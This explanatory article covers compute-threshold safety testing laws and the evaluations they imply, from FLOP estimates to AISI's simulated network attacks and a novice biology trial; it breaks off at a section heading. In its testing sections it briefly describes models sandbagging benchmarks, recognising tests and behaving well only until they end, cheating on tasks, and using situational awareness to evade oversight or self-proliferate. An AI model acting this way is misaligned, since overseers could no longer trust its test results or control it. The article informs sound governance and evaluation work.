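# Safety testing duties triggered by training-compute thresholds

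## What is a testing duty triggered by a compute threshold?

A testing duty triggered by a compute threshold is a rule that requires the developer of an artificial intelligence model to test it for dangerous behaviour, or account for such tests, once the computation used to train the model passes a set amount. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and American state laws set it at 10^26. Both target the few largest general-purpose models, of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers fear that such models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, automate attacks on computer networks, or escape human control. The amount of computation cannot show whether a model can do any of this, so the threshold only determines which models must be examined.

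### Training and the FLOP

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called an architecture. Training adjusts the parameters. To train a language model, a program feeds it text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and then shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Pre-training, the long and expensive stage, repeats this process over an enormous body of text. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on narrower material.

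Training a model consists of arithmetic on numbers that computers store in "floating-point" form, which is roughly the scientific notation of a pocket calculator. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps in training is the model's training compute. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's performance the car's speed.

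In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that data centres use for AI, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 and about ten thousand to reach 10^26, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price and leaving out salaries and every run except the final one. The European Commission's estimate for a model at the EU threshold is higher, in the tens of millions.

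### Red teaming, evaluation and pre-deployment testing

Laws and company policies use these three terms almost interchangeably, although they describe different things.

Red teaming is a testing method in which testers act as adversaries, trying to make the model produce something harmful or to get around its safeguards. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). Evaluation is a broader term for any systematic measurement of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, giving a model a hundred hacking exercises and counting how many it solves is an evaluation, even if no one plays the adversary. Pre-deployment testing is testing by any method before the model is released to the public. A red team can also test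 a model after its release.

Model evaluation and red-teaming overlap, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act counts adversarial testing as part of the "model evaluation" it requires. But the two can give different results. Suppose a model knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it. An evaluation with the refusals switched off will find the knowledge, while a red team that fails to get past the refusals will not, and both results are correct. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by defining its scope to include models with dangerous abilities even if developers released them with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities.

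### A cheap measure first, then costly tests

A rule that covers every model with dangerous capabilities is hard to apply, because finding out which models have them takes the very tests the rule is supposed to require. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues acknowledged this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Their definition covered highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, so somebody would have to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous before knowing whether the regulation applied to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed line for compute. That works for a research report, but a company about to rent ten thousand chips needs a more definite way to tell whether a rule covers its model.

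Training compute gets around the difficulty because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, from the planned architecture and amount of data. Heim and Koessler therefore call the compute threshold an "initial filter". They argue that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator and carrying out tests. Requirements that are expensive or hard to reverse should wait for the better evidence that the tests supply. They point to similar arrangements elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins a full ecological risk assessment only after checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, regardless of their other characteristics.

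Suppose a company plans to train a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP of compute. Ten thousand A100 chips running at full speed would take about sixteen weeks, and the chips would cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

The filter comes first and requires only arithmetic. The planned training compute is three times the EU threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. At this point nobody has learned anything about what the model can do, and it may not exist yet.

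The company then tests the model. If the testers find that it solves beginners' hacking exercises, fails against a realistic network, and gives a biology novice no more help than a textbook would, that is a reason for light safeguards. The Act also allows a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having crossed the threshold, and Heim and Koessler approve of this provision because compute is only a rough guide to risk. If the testers instead find that the model corrects the novice's mistakes until the recipe for a pathogen works, that finding is the reason for strong safeguards, and it would be just as strong a reason if the model had needed only a tenth of the compute.

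The same model would not be a "frontier model" under the US state laws, because its 3 × 10^25 training operations are less than a third of their 10^26 threshold. Executive Order 14110 would not have covered it either, unless the company had trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes, for which the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23. A model that talks a novice through making a pathogen is equally dangerous in Brussels and in Sacramento, but the rules in each place select different models.

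### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

"Threshold" has three meanings in this field, and much confusion comes from switching between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes them by what they measure and what they are useful for. The table below follows the one in that paper, with examples added.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Function |
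|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act | Initial filter for scrutiny, oversight and precautions such as security |
| Capability threshold | What the model is able to do | Instructing someone in how to acquire a biological weapon | Key trigger for additional safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | A limit on how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a stated amount of damage | Ideal but immature guide to decisions; also helps to set capability thresholds |

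Older industries set limits on risk itself. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Limits like these are appealing because they concern what people care about and let a regulator compare a cyber risk with a biological one in the same units.

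Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advise against relying on risk thresholds for AI, because nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough. They recommend that the company or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace the ways a model could cause harm and work out at which level of ability the risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can hope to determine whether the model has reached it.

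The harm a model does depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and seldom how likely that was, which can make the thresholds stricter than the risk warrants. A capability threshold is thus a stand-in for risk, though a much closer one than compute. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would not use a compute threshold to decide whether a company may release a model.

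The labels in company documents do not reliably show which kind of threshold a company means. OpenAI's 2023 policy used the term "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what its models could do and gave no likelihood or severity of harm.

### From proposal to law

The idea moved from a white paper into law within months. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group drawn from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed that governments register the developers of the most capable models and hold them to safety standards, including risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) described the tests themselves. An appendix to the white paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold but said that the group had no definite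 recommendation. That October, Executive Order 14110 used the same number as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce could define something better. The EU adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, with a threshold of 10^26, the same year, but the governor vetoed it. Heim and Koessler counted a handful of models that had probably crossed 10^25 by July 2024, including GPT-4, and none officially reported above 10^26. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called 10^26 a standard for additional scrutiny.

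### Three kinds of duty

Crossing a compute threshold does not always mean that a developer must test. The laws attach three different obligations to it.

A duty to test requires the developer to run tests. The clearest case is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing. A provider that ran no tests would be in breach even if its model turned out to be harmless. The weak point is the standard, because someone has to decide what counts as the state of the art in a field where the methods are new.

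A duty to report obliges the developer to hand over what it has found. Under Executive Order 14110, until the government had issued guidance on red teaming, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. Heim and Koessler read the order as requiring companies to report on tests but not to run any. This is more careful than the common description of the order as requiring red teaming, which they also use in their introduction. They think the order still pushed companies to test, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible. That is plausible for a famous company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one that few people have heard of.

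A duty to follow one's own policy requires the developer to write down how it will assess and handle severe risks, publish the document, and follow it. California's SB 53 of 2025 takes this form, requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework, according to the digest on Plural Policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can check and the state can enforce. According to the legislature's findings, as recorded in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the aim is transparency. Lawmakers don't have to specify tests that may be out of date in a year. But the company decides much of the policy's content, so a developer with a vague policy has less to comply with than one that promised a great deal.

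All three are mandatory. By contrast, the executive order on AI that the White House released in June 2026 provides for government testing of models within 30 days of their public release, but the review is voluntary, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

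Suppose the imaginary company builds a successor with four times the compute, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and is large enough for California's framework rule to apply. The new model exceeds both compute thresholds. In Europe, the company must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods. In California, the company must follow its own published framework, so how demanding the tests are depends a good deal on what it wrote in that framework.

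## Why is training compute used to choose the models to test?

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of using compute to choose which models to test. They credit it with six properties: it rises with a model's capabilities and risks, is easy to calculate, is known to developers before training starts, is hard for them to cheat on, can be checked by outsiders, and rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes much the same case, but Heim co-wrote both works, so they are not independent support. Each property depends on facts about how companies build AI, and some of these facts are much better established than others.

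### From compute to risk

The link between training compute and risk matters most, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is also the most disputed. They argue for it in three steps, linking compute to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk.

Researchers call a model's average prediction error its loss. In many experiments, loss has fallen in a regular pattern as training compute grew. These patterns, known as scaling laws, are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly the same proportion. This is the best-supported part of the argument, although scaling laws describe past experiments and are not guaranteed to continue.

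Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks, but performance on these tasks improves less smoothly than loss does. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because testers often mark an answer as either right or wrong. A model that gets nine steps of a ten-step calculation right then scores zero, the same as one that gets none right. A regulator who knows a model's compute can therefore make a fair guess at its loss, but not at whether it can yet break into a particular kind of network.

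The inference from capability to risk is the weakest step. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and which group benefits more depends on many things besides the model.

These weaknesses compound. If each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they expected the relationship to weaken gradually rather than collapse. Some later work is more critical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model that reasons at length before answering may need only a hundredth of the training compute to reach the same capability.

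### Early knowledge and outside checks

There is good reason to think developers know their compute in advance, because they work out how long a run will take and what it will cost before booking tens of thousands of chips. Knowing early also lets them take precautions during training, such as protecting the unfinished model against theft. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit the resources for pre-training. They also call for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that the run will cross the threshold.

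A training-compute threshold is hard to cheat because, with a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, is easier to cheat because a company can tune a model to do badly on the questions while keeping the ability they measure. But training methods improve, and a developer with a better method can stay under the compute threshold without giving up any capability. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than evasion, which may be fair to the developer, but it still means the regulator misses the model.

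The weakest of the practical claims is that outsiders can check how much compute a developer has used. Heim and Koessler are referring to cloud companies that rent out chips, which can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. This works less well for companies such as Google and Meta, which run their own data centres. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant runs.

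Somebody could build a system to check training compute, but for now outsiders have difficulty estimating it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 but rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It inferred several others from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, which outsiders would use to make better estimates.

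Training compute is a good indicator of cost for now, since ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much at a given price. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from $70 million to $7 million in about seven years, and the threshold would start to cover the small developers it was meant to exempt.

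### What other measures would miss

Heim and Koessler compare compute with ten other measures. The table gives their ratings for the main ones, which they describe as a first pass, and adds the dangerous models that each measure could miss. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as a reference model's would count as 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

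| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of cheating | Known before training? | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | Efficient or specialised models that needed little compute |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | Small models trained on a great deal of data |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Models trained on a small but excellent dataset, if the regulator counts only volume |
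| Capability evaluations, including benchmarks | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Models that underperform on the test |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Models with abilities that the reference test does not reflect |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Unreleased, stolen or little-used models |

Parameters are easy to count, but some designs use only a fraction of them for each word, which raises the count without making the model proportionally more capable. Developers can also remove parameters after training with little loss of ability. The number of users is a better guide to harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, and the AI Act lists it among the factors the Commission may consider. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to give user numbers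 a larger role, which could bring more providers under the rules. But a model with no users can still be stolen, a risk that user numbers don't measure.

Training cost could also be used to choose which models to test. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would buy twice as much 2.1 years later. A fixed cost threshold would therefore exempt larger and larger training runs over time.

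Training compute is used because it can be estimated before a model exists. Other proxies in this table correlate better with risk, but they come too late because they require a model to evaluate. Heim and Koessler therefore call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", since the two serve different purposes.

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter. In their view, crossing a threshold can justify precautions that the developer may drop if tests show them to be unnecessary, but it should not generally settle which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act mostly fits this principle. The provider of a model above the Act's threshold must mitigate systemic risks and secure the model, unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler would have the Act's codes of practice adjust those measures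 to the test results. They would leave compute out of rules on copyright, privacy or discrimination in hiring, where a small model can cause as much harm as a large one.

### Choosing the number

A threshold set too high exempts dangerous models from the testing duty, while one set too low makes developers test harmless models and gives the regulator more reports than it can read.

Testing a model is worthwhile when p × H is greater than T, where p is the probability that a model trained with that amount of compute is dangerous, H is the harm that testing would avert if it is, and T is the cost of the tests. For example, if the tests cost $1 million and would avert $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model (both figures are invented), any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous is worth testing. Since p should rise with compute, the threshold should be the amount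 of compute at which p reaches T divided by H.

Unfortunately, nobody knows p at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so proposals have mostly taken existing models as their reference point. Heim and Koessler describe three options as they stood in 2024:

- Between 10^26 and 10^27, a threshold would cover only models larger than any yet built, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. Executive Order 14110 took this approach.
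- Between 10^25 and 10^26, it would include the largest existing models, some of which arguably showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. This was the EU's choice.
- Between 10^24 and 10^25, it would leave a wide margin of safety at the price of many needless tests.

A regulator might lower the threshold by about a factor of ten as a buffer, because developers may later find better ways to improve a model they have already trained.

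People who expect a larger H choose a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training above 10^24 FLOP and to monitor it from 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in about a week. The paper says it would be better to limit capabilities directly, but it uses compute as "an available proxy".

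A general compute threshold is most likely to miss specialised models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, citing its biological data and state-of-the-art protein design. These are reasons to examine the model closely, but they do not establish that it is dangerous. One response to the problem was the much lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. There is little research on scaling laws in biology, and data quality matters more there. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many laboratories could fall under the rule.

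### How many models are above each threshold?

The number of models falls steeply as the threshold rises. By mid-2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, by Epoch AI's count, and between 50 and 100 had passed 10^24, according to the superintelligence treaty proposal. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22, whereas Heim and Koessler had counted a handful a year earlier. Only two models on Epoch AI's list had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labelled speculative.

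Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 in its median scenario, which continues past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. The other two scenarios are meant as plausible extremes. For each future year, the paper estimates the size of the largest run from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumes the year's other models are distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010.

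| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | New notable models in 2030 | Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

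The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or state of the art, and it counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions once. A law that counted versions separately would cover more models. The projection could also be too high, because all three scenarios assume that the yearly number of notable models grows, whereas Stanford HAI reports fewer in 2025 than in 2024. That could be a real decline or a delay in reporting. Epoch AI had already found an apparent fall since 2021, which it attributed mainly to gaps in its data. The exact totals are therefore very uncertain, but even the conservative scenario has dozens of models above a threshold that almost no models had crossed by mid-2025.

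### Fixed and moving thresholds

The EU and Executive Order 14110 both set a fixed threshold and left officials to update it. A threshold could instead rise automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Under Epoch AI's median scenario, such a rule would cover about 11 new models in 2030, few enough that a regulator could plausibly examine them one by one.

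There are reasons both to lower a fixed compute threshold over time and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates that Epoch AI cites put algorithmic progress at between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 after between 17 months and four years. But lowering the threshold at that pace would cover more and more small companies and academics. If experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them, the threshold should rise instead. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency", which Heim and Koessler suspect is a confusion. Cheaper chips let more people train a model of 10^25 FLOP, but they do not make that model more dangerous.

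Heim and Koessler interpret the AI Act as setting a standard that changes over time, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under this interpretation, the Commission has to keep raising the compute threshold as the largest models grow. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly for this purpose.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady by releasing older and smaller models from scrutiny, whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A threshold set at one tenth of the maximum would then be 100 times the compute of the largest 2025 run. A new developer could build a model as capable as any from 2025 without reaching the threshold.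 If that model could help someone make a pathogen, the existence of much larger models would not reduce the danger.

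## What do the required tests consist of?

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifies which tests a developer must run on a model above a compute threshold, so the content of the tests comes mostly from researchers and company practice. Before either law passed, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described what the tests should look for. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, so it is partly the developers' own account of how they should be checked.

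### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues want testers to run two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how capable a model is of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure its propensity to do so. By extreme harm they mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states.

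A tester can show that a model is able to break into a network by seeing it happen once, but showing that the model won't deceive its users requires evidence about all the situations it will meet, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations for this reason. A chatbot's statement that it does not mind being shut down, for example, reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

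Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, and they did not consider it complete.

| Capability | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, then evading detection |
| Deception | Telling believable lies, impersonating people, keeping track of what to conceal |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs, or talking them into things they would not otherwise do |
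| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or making existing ones better at dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Telling whether it is in training, under test or in use |
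| Self-proliferation | Escaping its environment, earning money and buying computing power to run other AI systems |

Some of these capabilities could be used directly to cause harm. Others, such as situational awareness, matter because they would help a misaligned model evade human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst cases to combine several capabilities, and noted that a user or a hired worker can supply one the model lacks.

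One proposal is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable of causing extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Before deploying it, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves well. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, even if nobody has seen the model use a dangerous capability harmfully.

### From test results to decisions

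Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect four kinds of decision. Before a large training run, a developer can test smaller or older models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. If results before or during the run are worrying, the developer should delay or pause training, find the cause, change the data or methods, or settle for a weaker model. Before deployment, the developer should decide whether to release the model and with what guardrails, then widen access gradually while watching for behaviour that the tests missed.

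Developers should also share the results outside the company. They could report alarming findings to regulators and each other, share their risk assessments for criticism, publish scientific results, and demonstrate dangerous model behaviour to policymakers. Security should also depend on the results. A developer would need to protect a dangerous model against thieves and disloyal staff, and protect its own computers against the model, by isolating it, monitoring it and requiring two people to approve any change to the systems that run it.

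Sharing results can conflict with preventing a race, because a company that learns of a competitor's strong results may rush out its own model with less testing. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold and wait until deployment to share the details.

### What evaluation cannot show

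Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Several of their reasons would remain however much the tests improved. Other companies may later release tools that make a model more dangerous. Nobody can list every route to a catastrophe, especially when a model may find its own. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones do not reveal them.

Other limits concern elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing time to bring out what a model can do. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that it performed much better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. Anyone who tested it before then would have underestimated it. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring it out. A model that can recognise a test could also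 behave well only until the test ends.

Testing can also make things worse. If a developer trains its models to pass a known set of tests, a good score is no longer evidence of safety. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and they recommend keeping some tests private. They also worry that a pass will give people false confidence, and that publishing test materials will help others build the dangerous capabilities being tested.

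### Question sets and expert red teaming

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question presents a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and the model must say what went wrong or what to do next. A low score suggests that a model is not yet much help with laboratory problems, if the testers elicited its abilities well. A high score is harder to interpret because experts write the questions in technical language, while the person the regulator fears may be a beginner who does not know what to ask and cannot recognise a wrong answer.

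Expert red teaming deals with part of this problem. Specialists try to get the model's help with a dangerous project and judge its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it. *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which more than a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift rating of two out of four. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes, usually at release.) Unlike a fixed question set, experts can ask follow-up questions and notice subtle mistakes. But such a rating is the opinion of a small group, and an expert has to guess how a novice would have fared with the same answers.

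### Agent tasks and the 32-step network attack

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and take many steps without a person guiding it. Testers give agents practical tasks in a simulated environment and check whether they succeed. The usual short hacking task is a capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence.

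The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first completed attack on it. The attack has 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database, which requires stealing passwords or other credentials and moving from one machine to the next. The testers group the steps into nine milestones to give credit for partial progress. They give the AI agent standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

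Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, not in the control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

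Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six could be due to chance, though the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The exact rate matters less for judging whether the model can carry out an attack, because even one completed attack shows that it can.

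From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no human defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test may therefore have overstated the danger to a bank. It may also have understated what the model can do to a small firm, because the model was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

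A result like this applies to one version of a model at one budget. OpenAI (2026) faced a similar problem with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but more computation to answer. The company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

Results also depend on how the tests are scored. AISI uses its shorter hacking tasks to estimate the length of task, measured by the time an expert would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over the years. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the figure. It has timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. When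 METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Testers can fairly substitute a simulated network for a real one, but they need a real laboratory to find out whether a chatbot helps a beginner with bench work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

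Participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

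The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter of what they would otherwise be or more than doubling them.

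The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still,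 it suggests that these models were unlikely to triple a novice's chances of success.

That result may not hold for current models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. Developers had released several newer models by the time the results were published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. Participants also may not have got the best out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so such filters cannot explain the small effect. But a real project would be harder than the trial, which spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting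 up a laboratory.

The trial does show that a good score on biology questions can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in practice. But developers can't rely on such trials alone, because this one took eight weeks in a laboratory and six months to reach publication, which is too slow for companies that release models every few weeks.

### Tests of safeguards and of alignment

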